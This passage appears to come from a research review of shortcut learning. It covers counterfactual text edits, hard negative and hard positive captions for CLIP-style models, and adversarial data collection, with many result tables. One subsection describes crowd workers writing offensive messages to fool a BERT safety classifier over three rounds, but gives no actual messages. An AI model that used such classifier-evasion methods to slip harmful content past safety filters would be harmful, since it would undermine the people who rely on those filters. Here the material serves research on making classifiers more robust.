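The researchers trained RoBERTa 20 times on each set with varying settings and compared the median scores on MNLI, whose sentences come from a much wider range of sources than SNLI's. Training on the edited data gave better scores than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same amount of ordinary data, so the edits would have looked successful without that second comparison.

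One possible explanation is that the data with edited copies is less varied than the ordinary data. Huang and colleagues counted 21,500 distinct four-word sequences in the originals, 42,500 after adding the edited copies and 60,200 in the ordinary data. An edited copy repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a new example does.

The researchers also tried several challenge sets. On most of them, the model trained on edited data again did about as well as the one trained on the same amount of ordinary data. But it did worse than both of the other models, including the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, on a set that adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs. The phrase leaves the correct answer unchanged but contains a negation, which in SNLI often accompanies contradictions. The edits had apparently made the model more reliant on negation.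 All the models scored below 3% on HANS, so it was not useful for comparing them.

MNLI is an imperfect measure of shortcut reliance because crowd workers wrote its second sentences in much the same way as SNLI's. Negation and word overlap predict the label in both datasets, so a model that stopped using these shortcuts could lose as much accuracy on some MNLI pairs as it gained on others, a problem the negation test does not have. The MNLI result is therefore stronger evidence that the edits do not improve general accuracy than that they leave every shortcut in place.

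Huang and colleagues concluded that crowdsourced edits have no obvious value as training data if an edit takes as long to make as a new example. They still supported using such edits in tests, and suggested that expert guidance might make the training data more useful.

### When edits are cheaper than new examples

The assumption about time matters because a fixed budget buys more edits if they are cheap. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Crowd workers changed up to four words of a question, usually to reverse the answer, and kept trying until RoBERTa's confidence in the correct answer was low. The edits expanded the set from about 4,000 original questions to 17,000.

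Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edit r units. A group consists of one original and its edited versions, c questions in all. With a budget of b units, the number of groups is:

groups = b ÷ (1 + (c − 1)·r)

If edits cost as much as new questions (r = 1), a budget of 1,500 units pays for 375 groups of four, or 1,500 questions. If edits cost a third as much, each group costs 2 units and the same budget pays for 750 groups, or 3,000 questions.

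When an edited question cost as much as a new one, training on either kind gave about the same accuracy on two of the three test sets. When it cost a third as much, the edited data did about 10% better on Gardner and colleagues' BoolQ contrast sets and 5% better on questions from another dataset, MultiRC. Khashabi and colleagues conclude that edits are worthwhile when they cost at most 60% as much as new questions. They report the gains at that ratio inconsistently, as 9% and 4.5% in their introduction but 3 to 5% beside their chart. The MultiRC test had only 260 questions, so a 5-point gain would mean 13 more correct answers.

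The benefit therefore came from having more questions, so it depends on how much an edit costs compared with a new question. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and assumed that BoolQ's questions had cost $0.60 each, because they did not know the actual figure. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per edit, and their workers took about four minutes to revise a single sentence. Joshi and He cite a study of natural language inference data that found similar costs for edits and new examples.

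### Results by type of edit

Joshi and He's linear theory implies that a model trained on one kind of edit will neglect the features the editors did not change. To check this on real text, they used linguistic rules to sort the SNLI edits into six types. Some edits replace a word with another of the same part of speech ("swimming" with "running"), and others replace a whole phrase. The other four types are insertions, deletions, changes of quantity and changes of negation.

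Three types of edit had enough examples for training. For each type, the researchers trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 edited copies, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Each column in the table shows results on one type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity | Negation | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
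| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on negation edits, 14 points below the model that had seen no edits. Over the five edit types missing from its training data, the insertion-trained model averaged 65.9%, compared with 72.3% for the model trained on ordinary pairs. Training on word replacements also lowered the average on unseen types (67.5% against 72.2%), but training on phrase replacements did not (72.3% against 71.9%). Phrase replacements are the broadest type, since replacing a phrase can change almost anything in a sentence.

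BoolQ gave a more favorable result. Edited questions made up only 683 of the 9,427 training examples, because models trained on edits alone did no better than guessing. Adding one type of edit raised accuracy in 10 of the 12 tests on other types. Adding word replacements, for example, raised accuracy on questions with changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. The ordinary questions in the mixture may have kept the model from neglecting other features. But every test consisted of edits from the same project, whose workers had tried to write questions that were difficult for RoBERTa. The model may also have adapted to that kind of question.

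Joshi and He then kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types in it, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, which suggests that variety helps independently of quantity. However, insertions transferred worst of the three types in the table, and each added type reduced the share of insertions, so part of the improvement may come from having fewer of them.

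With all the types of edit included, training on 1,400 original and edited examples produced better MNLI accuracy than training on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The advantage disappeared at around 2,000 examples, and beyond that ordinary data was better. This fits the finding by Huang and colleagues, who used 8,300 examples. More ordinary examples keep adding new features, whereas crowd workers seem to repeat the same few kinds of edit. For models trained on BoolQ, adding more edited questions lowered the score on MultiRC.

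The benefit also depended on the model. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was about the same with edited data (60.2%) as with the same amount of ordinary data (59.7%), but RoBERTa's was lower with edited data (70.0%, against 73.8%). RoBERTa had more pretraining and may already have been able to learn from ordinary examples what the edits were meant to teach.

### How edits can strengthen a shortcut

In theory, counterfactual pairs make every shortcut uninformative, but only if editors leave the shortcut alone. Editors can easily turn a sentence that follows from the first into one that contradicts it by inserting "no" or "not". When Kaushik and colleagues' workers made this change to the second sentence, "no" was among the words they inserted most often. The edit is correct, since negation changes the meaning, but it adds another contradiction that contains a negation.

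Joshi and He found that contradictions were already the most common label among original pairs with a negation in the second sentence, and that the edited data increased their share. They then tested RoBERTa on pairs where negation misleads, and it did worse after training on the edited data than after training on the same amount of ordinary data. It scored 49.6% rather than 57.5% on the set with "and false is not true", and 55.7% rather than 63.3% on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions.

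The edits also made word overlap a stronger cue. In pairs where the first sentence contains more than 90% of the second sentence's words, the second sentence followed from the first more often after the edits. It is unclear whether this made the models rely more on overlap, because both models scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where overlap is misleading.

Text length may explain the difference between the two tasks. A film review usually expresses its sentiment in many places, so an editor has to change many intended features to reverse it. Flipping the label of a short inference pair often requires changing only one word, which leaves the rest of the evidence as it was.

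### Edits by language models

Language models can produce edits cheaply, which weakens the objection about cost, and they might also produce more varied ones. *CATfOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) provides most of the evidence that variety helps. For each SQuAD question, a program found a related passage, and a language model wrote a similar question about it. These questions vary much more loosely from the originals than the crowd workers' edits do. Adding roughly 50,000 to 70,000 of them to SQuAD raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on six other datasets by 1.9 to 4.2 points, depending on the language model that wrote them. An older method, whose questions stayed closest to the originals, raised it by 2.9 points.

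Sachdeva and colleagues report that more diverse questions tended to produce larger gains, but the pattern is inconsistent. When their seven sets of generated questions are compared in pairs, the set less similar in meaning to the original questions had the larger gain in 13 of 21 pairs and the smaller gain in 6, with 2 ties. Two equally diverse sets gained 2.95 and 4.08 points.

The gains were also small on the test most informative about shortcuts. Accuracy rose by no more than 1.5 points on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, compared with up to 9 on TriviaQA. The comparison model received no extra training data, so much of the improvement could come from training on more passages.

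More recent work has returned to small edits. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text to change a classifier's prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on original examples and edited copies. The ranges cover six kinds of feedback. In the inference examples, the language model edited only the second sentence.

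| Training data | Film reviews | Amazon reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9% | 75.0% | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Originals and edits by people | 92.7% | 89.5% | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Originals and edits by OLMo2-7B | 87.9–93.1% | 88.0–89.3% | 37.5–44.1% | 33.1–36.9% |

The contrast between sentiment and inference also appears with generated edits. They did almost as well as human ones on reviews but hardly helped on inference, where guessing would score about 33%. Even with a much larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, MNLI accuracy was between 33.4% and 37.4%. Wang and colleagues describe the advantage of human edits as marginal, which is true for reviews but not for edits to the second sentence in SNLI. The classifiers trained with edited data also had more training examples than the one trained without it, so the comparison can't separate the value of the edits from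 the value of extra data. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) has the same weakness, since it compares training on 500 examples and their generated copies with training on the 500 alone.

The checking step could bring shortcuts into the data. An edit passes when the classifier's prediction changes, whether or not the correct label does. If the classifier associates "not" with contradiction, inserting "not" may be enough to pass. Some of the feedback given to the language model even includes the words that influenced the classifier most.

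A language model does not automatically make varied edits either. In *SALAD* (2025), the prompt specifies which parts of speech to change, and the edits for natural language inference leave out the neutral label. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) identified four types of recurring mistakes in generated edits across six languages and found that such flaws limited the gains in both accuracy and robustness.

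## Experiments with near-miss image captions

Small edits can also test and train models that match images with captions. A hard negative is a caption that a small edit has made false, and a hard positive is one that a small edit has left true. If a picture shows a cutting board next to a pan, "cutting board far from pan" is a hard negative and "cutting board near pan" is a hard positive. The early benchmarks and training sets had hard negatives but no hard positives.

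### Why CLIP can ignore word order

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind. One network turns the image into a vector, or list of numbers, and a second separately does the same with the caption. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is higher when their directions are closer.

In training, CLIP receives a batch of images with their captions and has to match them. For each image, it calculates how much of the total score goes to the right caption:

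share = e^(right caption's score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all captions in the batch

(CLIP first multiplies the scores by a constant.) Training pushes this share towards 1, and does the same in the other direction, from each caption to the images.

A random training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so CLIP can find the picture for "the horse is eating the grass" by detecting only a horse and some grass. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that ignoring word order is therefore a shortcut. When they shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections, most models still matched captions with images almost as well as before.

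They then built a benchmark, ARO, on which this shortcut fails. It has more than 50,000 cases. In some, the model must choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In others, it must choose between "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched ...", or pick the original caption over four scrambled versions. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of the cases with swapped attributes, where guessing would score 50%.

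To fix this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the same kind of near-miss captions. A program made them by swapping nouns, adjectives or phrases within each caption of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Adding these false captions to each training batch doubled the number of captions the model had to choose from for each image. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations, up from CLIP's 63%, 71% on attributes, up from 62%, and 86% on scrambled COCO captions, up from 46%.

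### Rejecting captions without seeing the image

Without looking at the picture, a model can reject a caption in which grass eats a horse, because the caption is implausible. In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two text-only models, one that scores plausibility and one that scores grammar. On nine of the ten tasks in three existing benchmarks, at least one of these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models. On ARO's attribute test, for example, the plausibility model scored 82.6% and the best CLIP model 63.4%. The lead on ARO's relation test is less certain, because the plausibility model scored 61.7% and Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported 63% for a CLIP model that scored only 51% in *SUGARCREPE*.

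Despite this flaw, ARO was still of some use for testing the original CLIP, whose low scores suggest that it made little use of either word order or plausibility. But training on the same kind of false captions rewarded models for exploiting the flaw. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) found signs of this in NegCLIP. NegCLIP scored 80.5% on ARO's relation test overall, but only 48.6% on a group of cases where the wrong caption is more plausible. The original CLIP did better on those cases.

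Hsieh and colleagues built a new benchmark, SugarCrepe, to remove the flaw. ChatGPT wrote fluent and plausible false captions, such as "A flock of ducks play fight in the water" for a picture of two bears. People removed any that were actually true of the picture. A program then discarded examples until the true caption was more plausible than the false one only half the time, and more grammatical only half the time. Both text-only models therefore scored about 50% on the 7,512 remaining examples.

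For comparison, the researchers also made the older kinds of false captions for COCO images. The table includes a control model that they fine-tuned on ordinary COCO captions.

| Test | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned on ordinary captions | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older style: word replaced | 75.7% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Older style: words swapped | 71.6% | 68.8% | 94.4% |
| Older style: negation added | 76.9% | 61.2% | 83.5% |
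| Older style: words shuffled | 72.1% | 63.0% | 90.5% |
| SugarCrepe: word replaced | 80.8% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| SugarCrepe: words swapped | 63.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| SugarCrepe: words added | 75.1% | 85.6% | 87.3% |

NegCLIP beat the control model by an average of 21 points on the four older tests, but by only 2.3 points on the three SugarCrepe tests. It scored 9.6 points higher on SugarCrepe than the original CLIP, but fine-tuning on ordinary captions produced about three quarters of that gain. SugarCrepe also uses COCO photographs, so any training on COCO may help.

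The clearest case of a learned flaw is a version of NegCLIP trained with false captions that all contained an added "no" or "not". It scored 99.5% on negated captions, 38 points above the control model, but its scores on every other test were within 1.3 points of the control's. It had apparently learned that a negation marks a false caption.

SugarCrepe has shortcuts too, because its filter removed only cues that two particular models could detect. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model and tested it without the images. It scored 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for CLIP. Length is one remaining cue, because a false caption made by adding words is longer than the true one. A language model that favors the more probable text, usually the shorter one, got more than 90% of those examples right.

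### When the edit leaves the caption true

Even a better set of false captions cannot show whether a model understands an edit or merely notices it. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this by adding a hard positive to each of 56,191 existing cases, for a total of 112,382 hard negatives and hard positives. In about half the cases, the edits replace a word or phrase, as with the cutting board, and in the rest they swap words. For example, "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door" in the hard negative and "the open door and the crouched cat" in the hard positive.

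The usual measure counts a case as correct when the original caption scores higher than the false one. Kamath and colleagues also required the hard positive to score higher than the false caption. Two people who ranked the captions for a sample of 200 cases reached about 99% accuracy. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 12.9 points under the stricter rule. The largest fall was 38.7 points, for DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives and on several machine-written captions for each image.

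These drops somewhat exaggerate the problem, because even a model that guesses would fall from 50% to 33.3%. Only two of the six possible rankings of three captions satisfy the stricter rule. Most of the fine-tuned models still scored higher than CLIP, but DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP on replacements shrank from 26 points to 2.

Kamath and colleagues do not report how often the hard positive beats the false caption, whether or not the original caption does, but this can be calculated from their published results. They report how often the false caption ranks between the two true ones, which they call brittleness. For DAC-LLM on replacements, this happened in 40.1% of cases. The original caption ranked highest in 38.7% (87.6 − 48.9), so the hard positive ranked highest in the remaining 1.4%. Adding the 48.9% of cases in which both true captions won gives 50.3%. The columns headed "Hard positive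 wins" show the results of this calculation.

| Model | Replacements: original wins | Replacements: hard positive wins | Replacements: both win | Swaps: original wins | Swaps: hard positive wins | Swaps: both win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 55.2% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 60.4% | 49.6% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 50.3% | 48.9% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 61.1% |
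| Trained on hard negatives | 73.9% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 74.3% | 71.8% | 60.5% |
| Trained on both kinds | 69.0% | 63.9% | 58.0% | 73.2% | 71.9% | 61.1% |

On replacements, DAC-LLM was very good at scoring the original caption above an edited one. When both captions had been edited and only one was true, it did no better than guessing, and worse than the original CLIP. This is strong evidence of oversensitivity, meaning that the model lowers the score of an edited caption even when the edit leaves it true.

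For swaps, by contrast, the fine-tuned models preferred the reordered true caption to the false one almost as often as they preferred the original, and clearly more often than CLIP did. Their lower accuracy under the stricter rule therefore comes mainly from having to get two comparisons right. Training on hard negatives seems to have taught them which attribute belongs to which object, at least in part, although some of the gain could come from choosing the more plausible caption, since a cat is more likely to crouch than a door.

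The hard positives in the replacement test use fixed substitutes for only 14 relations and 24 attributes, and two substitutions, "in" to "within" and "wearing" to "in", make up 60% of the relation cases. Some of the resulting captions are odd English, such as "woman grasping fork". Many of the false captions are odder ("woman helping fork"), so a model could reject them as implausible. DAC-LLM's exact scores might change considerably with a more varied set of words.

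### Why training on false captions causes oversensitivity

Kamath and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, in which every edit made the caption false. A model could therefore do well by detecting edits without interpreting them. NegCLIP's training, for instance, used edited captions only as wrong answers, so it never rewarded the model for giving one a high score. Label-flipping text edits largely avoid this problem because the edited copies include examples of every label. The caption data is closer to the SpuriVerse images, where the most prominent cue always pointed to a wrong answer.

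The average scores fit this explanation. On replacements, DAC-LLM's averages were 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the false ones and 0.131 for the hard positives. CLIP's were 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229, respectively. DAC-LLM also scored the original captions much lower than CLIP did, which could cause errors in systems that use such scores to filter images from the web.

Kamath and colleagues also argue that training on one kind of edit makes models oversensitive to the other, but the evidence is weak. Models trained on swaps had an average brittleness of 20.7% on replacements, lower than CLIP's 23.2%. Models trained on replacements averaged 23.2% on swaps, only slightly above CLIP's 21.7%.

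### Training on both kinds of edit

If the problem is that edits always make captions false, adding edits that leave them true should help. For each of 591,753 COCO captions, Kamath and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to write a hard positive (an edit that keeps the caption true) and a program to make a hard negative (an edit that makes it false). They then fine-tuned CLIP on the original captions and both kinds of edit, and compared the resulting model with one trained without the hard positives.

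After training on the hard positives, both true captions beat the false one in 58.0% of replacement cases, up from 55.7%, and in 61.1% of swaps, up from 60.5%. Accuracy on replacements rose more, from 58.5% to 63.9%, when only the hard positive had to beat the false caption. But accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.0% on the usual measure, which ignores hard positives, so a benchmark with only hard negatives would have ranked the better model lower.

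A model trained on hard positives without hard negatives did poorly, scoring 49.8% on replacements and 51.2% on swaps under the stricter rule. It had the opposite problem, since no edit in its training data ever changed whether a caption was true.

Loose paraphrases did not work as a substitute for hard positives. In a comparison of two earlier models, adding paraphrases to the training data left accuracy almost unchanged on replacements (44.5% and 45.0%) and lowered it from 61.6% to 45.4% on swaps. Kamath and colleagues conclude that such paraphrases increase oversensitivity, but their figures are mixed. Brittleness fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements and rose from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps.

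The benefit of hard positives also did not carry over from one kind of edit to the other. Adding them raised the accuracy of models trained only on swaps from 50.4% to 51.6% on replacements, but lowered the accuracy of models trained only on replacements from 57.7% to 55.6% on swaps. A developer would therefore need hard positives for each kind of edit that matters. Even the model trained on both kinds of edit remained more than 35 points below human accuracy.

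### Results from 2025 and 2026

A later benchmark, SugarCrepe++, adds a second true caption to SugarCrepe's examples. For a picture of a dog chasing a cat, a model must score both "The dog is chasing a cat" and "The cat is being chased by a dog" higher than "The cat is chasing a dog". In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested many models on both benchmarks. The SugarCrepe++ column below averages the five tests that involve images, on which guessing would score 33.3%.

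| Model | Further training | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 73.1% | 60.0% |
| NegCLIP | Hard negatives | 82.5% | 62.8% |
| CE-CLIP | Hard negatives | 85.2% | 47.6% |
| DAC-LLM | Hard negatives and varied captions | 86.4% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP | None | 79.5% | 63.5% |
| SigLIP | Ordinary captions | 81.7% | 64.0% |
| C²LIP | Captions and short phrases from them | 85.6% | 69.9% |

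DAC-LLM has the highest SugarCrepe score in the table and the lowest SugarCrepe++ score. CE-CLIP shows the same pattern. *Contrasting Intra-Modal and Ranking Cross-Modal Hard Negatives to Enhance Visio-Linguistic Compositional Understanding* (2023), which introduced CE-CLIP, had presented the model's 12-point gain on SugarCrepe as particularly noteworthy. NegCLIP improved slightly on both benchmarks, so training with hard negatives does not always lower SugarCrepe++ scores.

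Pham and colleagues' method, C²LIP, uses no hard negatives. It starts from SigLIP, a newer CLIP-type model, and trains it to match images with short phrases such as "a red couch" as well as whole captions. Another image may well contain a couch and something else red, so the model has to connect the color with the object. C²LIP beat SigLIP fine-tuned on the same captions, the fair baseline, by 3.9 points on SugarCrepe and 5.9 on SugarCrepe++.

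Hard negatives can also work when the true captions vary enough. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, put two unrelated photographs side by side and combined their captions. They made a false caption by swapping a word between the two. Training contrasts it with four true captions, one of which only changes the order of the sentences. One model trained this way scored 76.0% on SugarCrepe++ replacements, compared with 69.5% for CLIP, and 61.5% on swaps, compared with 45.7%. Its SugarCrepe scores were also higher than CLIP's. DAC-LLM also had varied true captions, but it contrasted each one with its own edited copy, so a model could still find the right caption by picking the unedited one. The two methods differ in other ways, so this may not be the whole explanation.

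Fine-tuning on hard negatives often lowered performance on ordinary tasks too. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported no substantial loss for NegCLIP, but Pham and colleagues found that its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. DAC-LLM fell to 51.1%. C²LIP lost less, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

These models only score how well an image and a caption match. There is less evidence for models that generate text about images. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) cites a result for Molmo-7B, an open model that other researchers had tuned on hard negatives. It scored 54.8% on Winoground, where a model must match two images with two captions that contain the same words. Each caption is true of one image and false of the other, so giving lower scores to captions that look edited would not help. But Winoground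 does not include true rewordings, so the score does not show whether the tuning made the model oversensitive to them.

In *PSF-Med* (2026), even the most capable general-purpose generative models sometimes changed their answers about medical images when a question was reworded without changing its clinical meaning. The test did not compare models before and after training on hard negatives, so it does not show whether such training would make the problem worse.

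## Experiments with examples chosen because models fail on them

A program that swaps words in captions can only make the kinds of false caption its designers had in mind. In adversarial data collection, people write examples without anyone having to name a weakness in advance. They see at once how a model answers, and earn points or money when it is wrong. If it is right, they can try something else.

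Examples that at least one good model has failed on should make a demanding test, but they have two drawbacks as training data. First, they are skewed towards the kinds of question the model gets wrong most often. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of questions about dates and about causes, and a model gets 5% of the date questions and 40% of the cause questions wrong. Date questions would make up half of the collection but only a ninth of a training set built from the model's errors. Second, some examples may be mislabelled. If the person who wrote a question marks a wrong answer as correct and the model gives the right one, the example looks like a model failure.

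### Early results from three rounds

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, used this method to improve a BERT classifier that flags offensive messages. In each of three rounds, crowd workers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that the classifier labeled safe, and the researchers then retrained it on them. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.60 in the third, so the classifier was becoming harder to fool. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model.

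The scores below are F1 scores, which here combine the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags with the share of flagged messages that are offensive.

| Training data | Messages written to fool a classifier | Messages written without a model | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.0 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Wikipedia comments and ordinary messages | 41.8 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
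| Wikipedia comments and adversarial messages | 67.6 | 83.7 | 78.0 |

The original classifier scored zero on the adversarial test by design, since every offensive message in it had fooled that classifier. Adversarial training helped most on adversarial messages and was worse than ordinary training on the other two tests. On the Wikipedia comments, the share of flagged comments that were offensive fell from 85% to 71%. A likely reason for the extra false alarms is that all the messages written to fool the classifier were offensive, while the harmless messages in the new data came from ordinary chat. The classifier was trained on many subtle insults but no equally tricky harmless messages, much like the caption models that trained on hard negatives without hard positives.

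In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues created the inference dataset ANLI in three rounds. Workers received a passage and a label, and had up to ten attempts to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model misclassified. The researchers then replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with about 163,000 of the new examples, keeping the total at about 943,000. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on the first round's test set, from 24.8% to 42.4% on the second's and from 31.1% to 40.5% on the third's. Its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by at most 0.1 points.

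Some of these gains may come from new shortcuts. A version of RoBERTa trained on all the data but given only the second sentence of each pair scored 46.3% on the second test and 42.8% on the third. The version given both sentences scored only 48.9% and 44.4%, so it may have learned mostly from patterns in how the workers wrote.

The tests of known weaknesses also suggest that the benefit was narrow. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on the set about numbers from 62.1% to 80.6%, although Liu and colleagues had found that simple rules also solve most of that set. The workers who wrote ANLI had concentrated on numbers and quantities, which were involved in 38% of a sample from the first round and 32% of one from the second. Accuracy hardly changed on the negation set, which adds "and false is not true" (61.9% to 62.2%), or on the word overlap set, which adds "and true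 is true" (67.9% to 67.4%). Nie and colleagues list negation and word overlap among the areas where ANLI was particularly useful, but these scores do not support that.

ANLI also has a drawback as a test, because a test written to fool one model is unfair to that model and its close relatives, and can rank them below weaker ones. Workers in the third round were trying to fool RoBERTa, which does better than BERT on SNLI and MNLI. But after both models had trained on the first two rounds, RoBERTa scored 20.4% on the third-round test and BERT scored 33.4%.

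### A randomised trial

ANLI's passages are much longer than SNLI's, and its workers had different instructions and incentives, so comparing the two datasets cannot isolate the effect of trying to fool a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, isolated that effect with a randomised trial of 984 crowd workers, of whom 741 wrote questions. The trial cost about $50,000.

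The researchers randomly assigned the writers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups wrote five questions about each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the openings of Wikipedia articles. Base pay was the same, but writers in the first two groups earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number about any given passage in all three. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into a set of successful attempts. Two chosen at random from the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT, went into a second set, and two of the five that other workers had written without a model went into the control set. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set.

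For testing, they used the three parts of AdversarialQA, the dataset that did well both as a test and as training data in the six-dataset comparison. They measured exact match, the percentage of questions for which a model marks precisely the right words. Training on successful attempts instead of ordinary questions raised RoBERTa's score from 12.8 to 21.9 on the part written against RoBERTa, from 20.0 to 30.2 on the part written against BERT, and from 40.0 to 46.3 on the part written against BiDAF. The gains are 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points. (The paper's text gives the last two as 9.3 and 6.2, which do not match its table.)

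RoBERTa scored lower on eleven of twelve other question-answering datasets after the same training than after training on ordinary questions. The exception was DROP, where it scored 34.1 instead of 24.4. DROP's questions often require numerical reasoning, and its creators had also collected them adversarially.

The table shows average exact-match scores, calculated from the published results for the questions aimed at BERT.

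| Training questions | RoBERTa: adversarial tests | RoBERTa: other tests | BERT: adversarial tests | BERT: other tests | ELECTRA: adversarial tests | ELECTRA: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts to fool BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 20.6 | 29.5 |
| Random attempts to fool BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 | 19.5 | 30.2 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 | 17.7 | 33.2 | 20.6 | 35.9 |

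All three models did better on both kinds of test when trained on a random sample of attempts to fool a model than when trained only on successful attempts. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the adversarial process may matter more than whether it succeeds. This fits the results on adversarial tests, where RoBERTa got the full gain from random attempts. On other tests, RoBERTa's losses came mostly from keeping only the successful questions, which lowered its score by 4.6 points, on top of a 1.3-point drop from replacing ordinary questions with ones from people who were trying to fool a model.

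Skewed selection probably explains part of that. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random attempts and only 50 of the successful ones. BERT was evidently good at finding dates, so workers wrote fewer "when" questions, and the ones they wrote rarely caused it to answer incorrectly.

Mislabelling could explain some of the rest. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. In ANLI, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of examples, but further annotators confirmed the writer's label for only about half of these (9.5% of all examples). If the question-answering data was similar, the set of successful attempts would contain many more wrong answers than the other two sets.

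Mixing in ordinary data did not fully solve the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the twelve datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the ordinary questions raised the average to 47.7 and adding the random attempts raised it to 47.0, but adding the 11,300 successful attempts, which had fooled BERT, lowered it to 42.2.

The trial shows that examples from one round of successful attacks are poor training data for question answering in general. It gives only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because it measured accuracy on other datasets. A model could rely less on shortcuts and still score lower because it has seen too few questions about dates. The twelve datasets also include TriviaQA and SearchQA, which are doubtful measures of shortcut reliance.

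### Twenty rounds on ten passages

When people write examples to fool a model that never changes, they have little reason to look for new weaknesses, because if questions about numbers fool it once, similar questions will keep fooling it. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adversarial data becomes more useful when the model is trained on each batch before people write the next one.

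They ran 20 rounds of natural language inference, with two possible answers (the second sentence follows from the passage or it doesn't). To make this affordable, they used only ten passages. Three separate groups of crowd workers each wrote 11,000 sentences:

- one group wrote without a model;
- one tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout;
- one tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round.

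At least three other workers checked each label. This left 7,684 examples from the first group, 7,102 from the second and 6,911 from the third. For a passage on Michael Faraday in the last round, a worker without a model wrote that his mother was named Margaret, while a worker facing the updated model wrote that he had at least nine uncles and aunts.

For the test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 examples about the same passages without using a model. They removed 21 examples that too many crowd workers had labelled differently. People got 93.2% of the rest right.

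After each of the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data did best. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data written against the updated model reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. Training on data written against the fixed model gave an accuracy between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant. The order was the same when a different model, ALBERT, was trained on the three datasets, but the range was smaller (83.1% for ordinary data, 84.6% for the fixed model's data and 85.8% for the updated model's). Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but the researchers consider adversarial examples better value in the long run because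 adding more ordinary ones had stopped helping.

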